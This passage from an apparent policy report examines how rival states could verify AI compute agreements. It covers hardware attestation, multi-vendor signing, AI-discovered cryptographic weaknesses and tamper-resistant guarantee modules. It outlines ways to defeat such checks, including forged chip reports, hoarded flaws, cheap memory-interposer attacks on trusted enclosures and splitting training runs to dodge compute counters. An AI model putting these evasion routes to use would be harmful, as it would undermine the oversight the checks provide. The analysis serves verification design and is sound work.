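The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also puts the duty on manufacturers. Its reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026. They require an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day deadline, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. The duty covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting without the system owner's permission. If A forged reports in its own data centre, it would be the owner, so the duty might never arise. The Act also exempts products made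 exclusively for national security, which could include a chip built to verify a treaty.

None of these rules would force a government to reveal a flaw that its own spies had found. A and B could add a stricter rule to their agreement, but neither could check what the other's agencies knew.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

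The NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to those standards faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families that most of today's signatures use.

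Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because publishing them would help attackers before anyone could switch algorithms. It looks different to the Chinese government, because Chinese systems use many of the same algorithms, and the rival US government learned of the weaknesses on an unknown date and has a say in who learns more. Nobody outside the US government can tell whether it exploited them before warning the public. In its favour, its public warning also lets rivals protect themselves, which a government intent on hoarding the flaws would be unlikely to allow.

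Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery more openly. HAWK, a signature scheme under consideration as a post-quantum standard, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halves the effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, and the one researcher involved was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

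The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave the US government an advance copy and published it on 28 July. No product used HAWK, so there was almost nothing to gain from keeping the attack secret. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a flaw in a chip its rival relied on.

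### When the algorithm is fixed in silicon

Anyone who learns to forge an algorithm's signatures can approve firmware, endorse chips that don't exist and sign reports in a real chip's name. Requiring signatures from five approvers doesn't help if all five use the same algorithm, because the forger can produce all five the same way. Splitting each key among several holders doesn't help either, because the forger doesn't need the key.

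If a signature algorithm is broken, ordinary software can switch to another in an update. But a chip whose read-only start-up code supports only the broken algorithm will keep accepting forged firmware, whatever software runs on top of that code. Ansari describes this problem in the proposed off-switch blocks for accelerators, which would check licences with circuits dedicated to one elliptic-curve algorithm, ECDSA. If ECDSA were broken, every block on every chip would accept forged licences.

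The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some systems, and doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength, but such chips can't take longer keys because their circuits are built for one key size. The agency has warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

A and B could make the fixed code require two signatures on all firmware, using algorithms based on unrelated mathematics. A forger would then have to break both algorithms. If the chip accepted either signature alone, breaking the weaker algorithm would be enough. If each algorithm had a 5% chance of failing during the chip's life and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real figure is probably higher, since an AI model that can break one may be good at breaking others.

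The choice of pair matters because, in a single week, AI findings raised doubts about some of the old algorithms and weaker doubts about their main replacements. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, but Anthropic concluded that it lowered long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the standards use.

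D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based signatures for secure boot because their security depends only on well-studied hash functions. A root of trust already needs a sound hash function to measure its software, so these signatures add no new mathematical assumption. The more compact hash-based schemes, XMSS and LMS, have signatures of 2,500 to 12,000 bytes, and the signer must track its one-time keys so that it never uses one twice. An approver that signs a few firmware versions a year can manage that. Recent versions of Caliptra already check an elliptic-curve signature together with a hash-based or lattice-based one.

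The chip's own reports are harder to protect, because it signs far more often than an approver does. It may be best to let firmware replace the algorithms used for reports. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, measures readiness by this ability to switch rather than by confidence in any one algorithm. But the approvers would have to agree on each replacement. A and B would also need to store hashes of past reports in the public log. Otherwise, once the algorithm failed, either state could forge a report with an old date, or dismiss a genuine one as a forgery.

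### What would make hoarding less attractive?

Neither side can verify a ban on hoarding flaws, so the remedies have to change the numbers in the model. An open bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a flaw, would build on the outside testing that Aarne and Petrie propose. Outsiders' published attacks on trusted execution environments show that they are good at finding flaws, and a government can no longer use a flaw once they report it.

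Some claims, such as a complete attack like the one on HAWK, are also quick to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the finder can share the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers keys. But no bounty is likely to persuade an intelligence agency to give up a flaw it values, and China's reporting rules could keep Chinese researchers from taking part.

Whoever found a flaw could be required to report it to every approver at the same moment, which would remove the head start that Washington had in December. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for disclosure to become a coordinated international effort, although it is hard to imagine American companies telling Beijing and Washington together about weaknesses in the whole internet's cryptography. A jointly owned chip is a more promising place to start. Simultaneous disclosure would still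 depend on the finder's honesty, and an approver could block the repair.

In a joint test team, engineers from A and B would attack the same samples in the same laboratory. One of them could notice a flaw and report it only to their own government. But A would know that B's engineers had studied the same circuit with the same tools, so A would have to assume a higher q.

Short device lifetimes limit how long anyone can exploit a flaw in the silicon. They also make a flaw easier to report, because a replacement is already on the way. But every new design needs another inspection and may contain new flaws. Frequent replacement is affordable for a small, separate security chip, but much less so for a block inside an expensive accelerator.

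AI-assisted search by both sides looks like the best of these remedies, because it can find flaws before manufacture, when neither state has much to gain from keeping them secret. Fifty searches would cost $5 million if each cost as much as the HAWK attack. If each search had a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, there would be a 92% chance that at least one found it. That figure assumes the searches are independent, but repeated runs of one model would probably miss some of the same flaws. A and B should therefore each use their own models, and accept that each may keep secret the best flaw it finds.

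### Do hoarded flaws now expire sooner?

Individual flaws probably stay secret for less time now that AI helps people find them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026. Known attacks have been slower to follow. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had found by July, though nobody can count the attacks that remain secret.

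In the model, with H at 20, A stops benefiting from secrecy once q reaches 20%. If B has a 2% chance of finding the flaw each month, A can keep it for 11 months before q reaches that level. If AI raises B's chance to 10% a month, A has only two months. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to the US process for keeping them, and an annual review seems slow if flaws stop being worth keeping this quickly.

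But when governments find flaws faster, they also have more to keep secret, and the better searcher gets most of them. Suppose a design has 100 flaws, government A is the better searcher, and each side searches independently and reports none of what it finds.

| A finds | B finds | Known only to A | Known only to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 40% | 48 | 8 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 | 0.9 |

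As both sides get better at finding flaws, A's private stock of them first grows about fivefold, then shrinks as B catches up. Better search therefore makes hoarding safer for the leader for a while, even though each flaw lasts less time.

It is unclear how far apart the United States and China are. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to discover new flaws, and cites this as a sign that the gap with the best closed models is narrow. But American companies made the December discoveries with models they had not released. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that China is B in the middle row of the table.

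A smaller design would reduce the danger but not remove it. If the shared root had 5 flaws instead of 100, A would still expect to know about two that nobody else did, and it may need only one to forge reports.

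## Does requiring chips from several vendors to agree solve the problem?

Requiring chips from several vendors to agree makes a secret flaw in one of them less useful. Suppose B accepts a report from A's data centre only when security chips from two makers have both signed it. If A knows how to forge reports from one chip, it still needs a flaw in the other. Aircraft designers guard against accidents in a similar way, by having several flight computers check one another. Sabotage is harder to guard against, because a saboteur can look for something that all the chips share.

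### How can chips check one another?

In the simplest design, an accelerator that finishes a job sends the log entry to security chips from different makers, and B rejects any entry that they haven't all signed. One stolen key is then not enough to forge an entry. But if the accelerator leaves a job out of the log, the security chips will sign an incomplete record even if none of them is compromised.

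The chips could instead repeat the computation and compare results. In an example from Hartnell and Battaglia, five operators run the same calculation, and the result counts only if at least three submit matching hashes. This works when honest machines always get identical answers. AI accelerators from different makers often get different answers because they add numbers in different orders and round as they go. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A comparison between accelerators therefore needs some tolerance, and A could try to hide a small change within it. Security processors that handle only hashes and whole numbers avoid this problem.

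Chips can also each hold a share of a secret. To split the key 1011 among three chips, the owner picks two random shares, say 0110 and 1100. Combining these bit by bit, as in commit-and-reveal, gives 1010. The third share has to turn 1010 into 1011, so it is 0001. Someone who steals any two shares still can't rule out any of the sixteen possible keys.

### One security processor from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each design and make a guarantee processor, to the same specification, to monitor accelerators. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They think this would work best with only two blocs whose members trust one another. It would raise costs, but they think an increase in security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% would be bearable.

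If B's processor had a backdoor that added stolen data to its reports, A's processor would produce a report without that data, and the mismatch would lock the device before anything left the building. The device would also lock if A's processor left forbidden jobs out of its report, because B's would include them. The two processors need separate keys, so their signatures can't match, and comparing them wouldn't reveal hidden data. Each processor should therefore use a signature scheme, such as BLS, that leaves no room for hidden bits.

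Third countries could also rely on this device, even without a chip industry. Each processor blocks the backdoors in the other, so Aarne and Petrie argue that an outsider only has to believe that the blocs aren't colluding. That is much easier to believe of the United States and China than of two allies. Still, the two leading AI powers might both gain from secretly exceeding a limit they expect everyone else to respect. An outsider also has to consider that A might defeat B's processor without B's help, by attacking it in the data centre or using a flaw B has missed.

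If a mismatch between the processors' outputs locks the accelerator, B could stop A's accelerators by building in a secret signal that makes its processor output one wrong bit. Accidental mismatches would also cause lockouts. If each of A's ten thousand accelerators had a pair of processors that disagreed by accident once in ten years, the data centre would have about three lockouts a day. A device that only reports mismatches could send B a one-bit warning and leave inspectors to find the cause. B would learn of the mismatch without receiving whatever its processor had tried to send.

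### What does a third vendor add?

Suppose B requires signatures from three vendors' chips and thinks each chip has a 10% chance of being compromised. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three can help forge a report is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and a single compromised chip can leak any data it handles or stall the system by not signing.

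| Signatures required | Forge a report | Stall the system | Leak data that every chip sees | Leak a secret split under the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Going from one vendor to three therefore makes forgery a hundred times less likely but nearly triples the risk of a leak. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note the same limitation in blockchains, where many machines agree on a result. Blockchains are good at executing correctly and staying available, but they don't keep data confidential by default.

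A 2-of-3 rule resists both forgery and stalling better than a single chip, so it looks like a good compromise as long as no two of the vendors are in the same bloc. A bloc with two vendors could forge reports alone.

Splitting a secret lowers the risk of a leak from 27.1% to 0.1% under the 3-of-3 rule, but only for data that no single chip has to use. Threshold signatures allow a signing key to stay split. An AI model can't practically stay split, because the accelerator needs the model's weights to run it. Methods for computing on split data exist, but they are far too slow for training a large model.

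To protect the model itself, A would do better to restrict what data can leave. A compromised chip may read the weights but have no way to send them out. If every output must pass through a gateway that A built, and a hidden message has a 1% chance of getting past it, the probability of a leak falls from 27.1% to about 0.27%.

The equal 10% chances of compromise fit a neutral observer's view better than A's or B's. B would probably assume the worst about a chip from A's bloc and trust its own much more. If B puts the chances at 100% for A's chip, 10% for a third country's and 1% for its own, the probability of forgery is again 0.1%. Nearly all of B's protection then comes from its own chip, which sits in a building that A controls.

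### Signal's three kinds of hardware

The messaging service Signal built a system of this kind to let people who lose their phones recover a secret key with a short PIN. The system has to limit the number of guesses, because a computer can try every four-digit PIN almost instantly. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang et al., 2024) describes this system, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which divides the job of limiting guesses among trusted execution environments from three vendors. Intel's SGX runs in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's and Amazon's Nitro in Amazon's own.

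A phone needs answers from all three chips to recover the key, so an attacker who breaks two still can't recover it. Each chip also stops answering after a fixed number of requests. If that limit is 10, an attacker gets at most 10 guesses at the PIN. If any two chips were enough, the attacker would get up to 15, because each guess would use only two of the 30 available requests. An attacker who broke all three chips would still have to guess the PIN, but could make unlimited guesses.

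Connell and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker: a Signal insider who can change the software, a cloud company that can tamper with its own machines, and an outside hacker. They assume nobody is likely to break all three vendors' protections before Signal learns of a problem and replaces the affected machines. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovery takes about a third of a second.

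Under the 3-of-3 rule, one failure stops recovery for everyone. Signal accepts this and writes that it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Most users would lose nothing, because their phones keep a copy and can make a new backup. B couldn't accept lost reports as easily, because A might cause a failure on purpose to hide a job.

The system didn't last. When the paper appeared in July 2024, Signal had given an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the rest. openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026) records that Signal had removed SVR3 from all of its code library's app interfaces by January 2025 and from the whole library by April. The log gives no reason. Signal kept SVR2, an older version that uses only Intel's SGX, and was still updating it in February 2026. *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* (jimio, 2025)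 says that the message backups introduced in September 2025 use a 64-character recovery key that never reaches Signal's servers. The key is long enough that Signal doesn't need a chip to limit guesses.

SVR3 shows that the method works at scale, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work between rival governments. All three vendors are American, so one government could pressure all of them. Signal also wrote the program that ran on all three vendors' hardware, so a mistake in it could have undermined every vendor's protection at once.

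### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that tested whether Intel's and AMD's protections fail independently. Both companies' trusted execution environments encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. Someone with physical access to the machine can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, then watch or alter the traffic.

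Battering RAM used an interposer that cost less than €50. According to Intel (2025), it redirected memory addresses so that an attacker could read and write protected data. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind the attack, reports that Intel and AMD had responded to an earlier attack with software fixes, which left the underlying hardware exposed. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observed memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that signs SGX attestations.

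These two attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory. In late October, the team behind WireTap announced TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers took secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. Earlier estimates had put the cost at around $170,000, which would not have deterred a state.

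The attack also requires control of the operating system and takes about three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A controls both the machines and the operating system in its own data centre.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic memory encryption that Intel and AMD processors both use. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker who knows what the processor is doing can build a dictionary that matches results to values. According to SC Media, both companies' chips use the AES-XTS encryption mode. Competition had not led the two companies to different designs, probably because deterministic encryption is faster and needs no extra storage.

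Nvidia's accelerators were vulnerable indirectly, because their confidential computing feature relies on a protected environment in the computer's main processor. The researchers could use keys stolen from that processor to run AI workloads with no protection and still pass attestation. B might have counted Nvidia's and Intel's attestations as two checks, but a single theft could defeat both.

Intel says that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections, and SC Media reports that neither chipmaker planned to issue mitigations. After WireTap, the cloud computing company Phala shut down its SGX machines and moved to Intel's newer TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing, but TEE.fail affects both.

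If the same attack breaks both Intel and AMD chips, three vendors protect B about as well as two. If each vendor's chips have a 10% chance of being broken, the probability of forgery rises from 0.1% to 1%. Signal's design would have been weakened less than this suggests, because an attacker would still have had to get inside two companies' data centres, and the researchers did not attack Nitro. A and B would lose the protection of separate data centres, because A would have every chip in one building. They could keep it only for a secret whose shares can stay in different countries.

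The attacks don't show that the processors Aarne and Petrie propose would fail together. A small security chip can keep all its working memory inside its package, so an attacker has no memory bus to tap. The attacker could still measure the chip's power draw or open the package, but the same technique might not work on two different designs.

### What else do rival chips share?

Chips from different vendors can have a lot in common. TSMC manufactures the leading processors of both AMD and Nvidia, so one corrupt employee there might be able to tamper with both. Chip designers around the world depend on software from a few mostly American firms, and many license processor cores from Arm in Britain. A bug in Caliptra could appear in chips from all four companies that developed it. Sharing a well-tested block probably makes each chip safer, but it also makes the chips more likely to fail together.

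Separate teams can make the same mistakes even when they share only the specification. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than chance would predict, usually because the case was difficult. Two blocs building processors to one specification should expect some shared mistakes. Differential fuzz testing before manufacture would miss these, because it exposes only the cases where the designs disagree.

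A small risk shared by all three chips can outweigh the risk of their failing independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a common weakness defeats all three, and otherwise they fail independently at 10% each. The probability of forgery is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the 0.1% for fully independent chips. Adding a fourth vendor barely changes it. A and B would gain more by making two chips as different as possible, with separate foundries, design tools and signature algorithms, but they would then have to inspect two unfamiliar designs instead of one.

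### Which American and Chinese chips could work together today?

Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon all offer attestation that outside customers use. In China, Hygon's processors have attestation with a Hygon root key, and Huawei offers attestation for protected environments on its Kunpeng processors. A few pairings of an American and a Chinese vendor are therefore possible.

| Pair | In its favour | Main doubt |
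|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | Both widely used | Same government, same weakness in memory encryption |
| AMD and Hygon | An American and a Chinese root key | Hygon started from AMD's design |
| Intel and Hygon | Separate root keys and different core designs, but able to run much of the same software | Hygon's protection descends from AMD's, and it is unclear whether the 2025 attacks work on it |
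| Intel and Huawei | Little shared design | Different software on each, and little outside testing of Huawei's attestation |

Intel and Huawei look like the most independent pair, though no rival governments are known to have used any of the processors in the table to check each other. The table covers only general-purpose processors. It is unclear whether any Chinese AI accelerator offers attestation that a foreign government could check, as it can with Nvidia's. An American and a Chinese processor could sign the same log today, but both would depend on an accelerator's own report of what it had run.

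*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that each vendor's reports have their own format, so a verifier such as B would also need separate checking code for each vendor. That code usually runs directly on the verifier's machine, where a bug or backdoor in one vendor's code can corrupt the results for every vendor. If B loaded Huawei's code next to Intel's, a flaw in Huawei's could make a forged Intel report look genuine, and a 3-of-3 rule would become a 1-of-3 rule without anyone noticing.

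Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose running each vendor's code in a sandbox, so that it can't touch anything else, and recording a hash of the code with the result. They demonstrated this for Intel's and AMD's attestation. B still needs each vendor's code to be correct about that vendor's chip, so B would be wise to write or audit the code itself.

### Who makes the part that compares the answers?

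Nobody has to build a shared device to compare signed reports. Each chip can sign separately, and B and third countries can check all the signatures on their own computers. Signal's users were in a similar position because their own phones combined the three answers, although they had to trust Signal's app.

The comparison has to happen inside A's data centre when the response must be immediate, such as locking the device or stopping a report that contains stolen data. If both processors send their outputs one bit at a time, a single logic gate can detect a difference, and one bit of memory can record it. A and B could build this circuit from a few dozen transistors large enough to see and test by hand, so neither would have to trust the other's chip factory.

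Each bloc could also make its own comparator, and the two could be wired in series so that a report leaves only if both approve it. One rigged comparator then couldn't let a bad report through, though it could still block a good one.

The wires are harder to trust than the comparator. A could cut the connection from B's processor and feed the comparator two copies of A's output, which would always match. B would notice if each report also needed a signature from B's processor. But a lock that acts on the spot would have to check that signature itself, and A could bypass the lock too. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that the comparator still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps several nested casings from different blocs.

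## Could rivals build a separate module around the AI chip?

A casing that both blocs trust could protect a whole accelerator, rather than just a comparator, together with a jointly made security chip. The accelerator's data would have to pass through the security chip, so A and B would need to trust the accelerator much less, whoever made it.

Baker and colleagues argue that separate hardware lets the AI chip and the module that checks its workloads each specialise. If one chip does both jobs, improving the checks can mean delaying or replacing the whole accelerator, which goes against its maker's commercial interests.

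The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure meant to reveal or defeat physical tampering. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea from a concept by David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research funding agency.

### What can the guarantee processor read and block?

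Depending on where it sits, the processor could read the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, its traffic with other accelerators, its internal performance counters or its power use. A rigged accelerator could falsify its own counters. Power use is harder to fake, but it reveals less about the workload.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. Whatever the accelerator does internally, its training data must enter and its results must leave through the interlock.

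The interlock also encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, A declares which accelerators will exchange data, and each guarantee processor sends its encryption key only to the approved ones. The processors can therefore limit how many accelerators work together, even if A secretly rewires the network. They can also hold back results or stop an accelerator whose licence has expired. If the agreement requires only reports, A and B can omit these controls, and the processor only signs a certificate for A to pass on.

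### Checking a workload against a rule

Suppose a rule forbids using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a list of the accelerators whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each has done. It attaches the list to everything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher number for any accelerator that is on both lists.

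| Event | Chip 1's list | Chip 2's list |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 does 2,000 operations | Chip 1: 2,000 | Empty |
| Chip 1 sends its result to chip 2 | Chip 1: 2,000 | Chip 1: 2,000 |
| Chip 2 does 1,000 operations | Chip 1: 2,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 |
| Chip 2 sends its result back | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000. If the chips exchanged only totals, chip 1 would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and count its first 2,000 operations twice. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

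A could try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. The interlock therefore hashes incoming data and accepts a large amount only if an auditor has vouched for it or there is proof that the hash is at least, say, three months old. Reaching 10^27 operations in ten runs of 10^26 would then require nine waits between runs, or 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, although the first run doesn't need one.

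The method also depends on an accurate count for each accelerator. To check the count, A could declare every operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random selection. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match one of the 192 processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, so it could repeat about one operation in 192. If A falsified 1,000 results, the processor would have a 99.5% chance of repeating at least one. If A falsified only 100, the chance would fall to 41%.

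Repeating declared operations can't reveal work that A never declared, but measuring power use and timing might. The interlock also makes secret work less useful because the results still have to pass through it, though A could hide small amounts of data in legitimate output.

### How the enclosure responds to tampering

A tamper-detecting casing can have a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which sets off an alarm. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage changes and rapid heating or cooling, and a battery keeps them working if A cuts the power. Another design derives the chip's secret key from the mesh itself, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

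What should happen next depends on the agreement. If the module only reports, it can erase its keys so that nobody can use it to sign false reports, and B can investigate when the module's regular "all OK" signal stops. A module that enforces rules has to do more than erase its keys, because A could openly abandon the agreement, cut open the casings and use the accelerators freely.

Petrie and Aarne therefore consider ways to destroy the accelerator. Capacitors could send a surge of voltage through it, or the chip could contain thousands of one-time fuses that disable it once they change state. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy circuits. Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

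Heat and repairs make a sealed casing harder to build. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or water has to flow through the casing without leaving a way in for probes. Petrie and Aarne also cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, A's ten thousand accelerators would have about five interruptions a day. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each accelerator, but it needs spare accelerators inside or a door for repairs.

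IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest US rating for this kind of physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats protection against tampering by states as a problem that needs more research.

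### Where could the module go?

A processor on the accelerator's own board has good access to data, but the accelerator's maker has to help design it in. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* instead proposes a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that sits beneath the accelerator's stacks of high-bandwidth memory. It observes the traffic between accelerator and memory, so it could record instructions, take snapshots or rerun randomly chosen parts of the computation. It would be hard to bypass because the accelerator needs that memory to work.

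Memory makers have already put processors in similar places. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Samsung product with small arithmetic units inside the memory stack, and SK Hynix has built a comparable chip. These processors speed up calculations rather than check rules, but they suggest the location is practical. Both firms are South Korean, so China might worry about US influence over whoever made the chiplet.

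A replacement network card could go into existing servers. Amazon already uses its own cards to separate customers from one another. But a network card can't directly observe traffic between accelerators in the same rack, because that traffic uses faster links instead. In one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 accelerators can work together without sending anything through a network card.

The last variant is a tamper-evident box around existing equipment. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks, with radio jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections. The box forces almost all data through cables that B can monitor, but doesn't check workloads itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes doing that monitoring without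 a shared processor. Some leakage is acceptable in this design because copying a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

| Variant | What it can observe | When it could be fitted | Estimated burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor on the board | Data entering and leaving the accelerator, and possibly its memory | In new accelerators, after one to four years of design work | About 3% of computing power to encrypt the fast links |
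| Memory chiplet | Traffic between accelerator and memory | In new accelerators with modified memory | About 11% of computing power if all memory traffic needs encryption |
| Network card | Traffic between servers | In existing servers, within two to four years if integration is easy | About 0.5% of computing power to encrypt that traffic |
| Box around racks | Signs of tampering and stray signals | Around existing servers, perhaps within one to three years | Parts cost less than 1% of the cluster |

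The percentages for encryption are Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates for Nvidia's H100, based on about 75 operations per byte. Dedicated circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept 1–2% in extra cost normally, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political support.

Newer accelerators may make retrofitting harder. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, announced in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. An outside module on one of those connections couldn't read the data without the keys. Nvidia, an American company, would therefore have to cooperate, even though A and B wanted a module that didn't depend on the accelerator's maker.

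### What has anyone built?

Many of the parts exist, but most of the evidence for a complete module comes from designs. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, but give no test results. *Can hardware save us from software* names two startups working on enclosures. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil is working on instant destruction after tampering. The paper also says that progress on hardware security seems to have stalled, because the work needs a lot of money and may not earn much.

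The proposed budgets are small compared with the cost of a large AI data centre. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent effort would cost $10–100 million. They estimate that designing the guarantee processor's circuits would take 10–40 person-years and adapting existing tamper-evidence methods would take 2–10.

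MIRI's box is also only a design, from three weeks of research. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures block radio signals well enough, but nobody in the study built the full combination or had a hostile team attack it.

### Who would make each part?

A and B could design everything together. For the enclosure, they would have to be unusually open, because makers of secure enclosures often rely on keeping their methods secret. Each government would have to either tell its rival which attacks it knew about or quietly let a weak design through. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state steering the design towards an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat.

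Nested casings would let each side rely partly on its own work. Suppose B makes an inner casing for A's accelerators and A makes an outer one. A might know a secret way through its own casing, but it would still have to get through B's. If B has hidden a transmitter in the inner casing, A's metal outer casing can block the signal. But B can't examine its casing until A opens the outer one, and the accelerator's heat has to pass through both.

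If A and B instead built the enclosures for each other's chips, each would have a strong reason to make an enclosure that the other couldn't defeat. B might leave itself a secret way in, but to use it B would need access to A's building, which A can refuse.

Aarne and Petrie would exchange only the enclosures, because exchanging guarantee processors would be unsafe even if B's agents never entered the building. An ordinary licence message could trigger a flaw in the processor's licensing, and A might have to accept those messages to keep its chips working.

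This argument works best for a casing that only reveals tampering. A casing that can destroy the accelerator contains its own off switch, and B could build in a trigger that responds to a radio signal or a particular date. Separating the trigger from the guarantee processor does little to protect A if B designed the trigger. A and B could exchange tamper-evident casings, but they should design any self-destruct mechanism together or leave it out.

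### Is the module really easier to trust?

The module has a clear advantage over an accelerator because its design can be public. B's engineers could study all of it without learning how to make A's best AI chip. The same design could also stay in use while accelerators change every year or two, at least if the module doesn't have to keep up with their growing data rates.

The module may not be very simple, though. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so a processor with 1/192 of its computing power might need roughly a billion. That is far more than in the small security chips that inspectors could plausibly check in full. A network version might also have to encrypt 800 gigabits a second, which would probably rule out the old manufacturing processes that are easiest to inspect. Petrie and Aarne say a less powerful processor could work, but it would repeat fewer of A's calculations.

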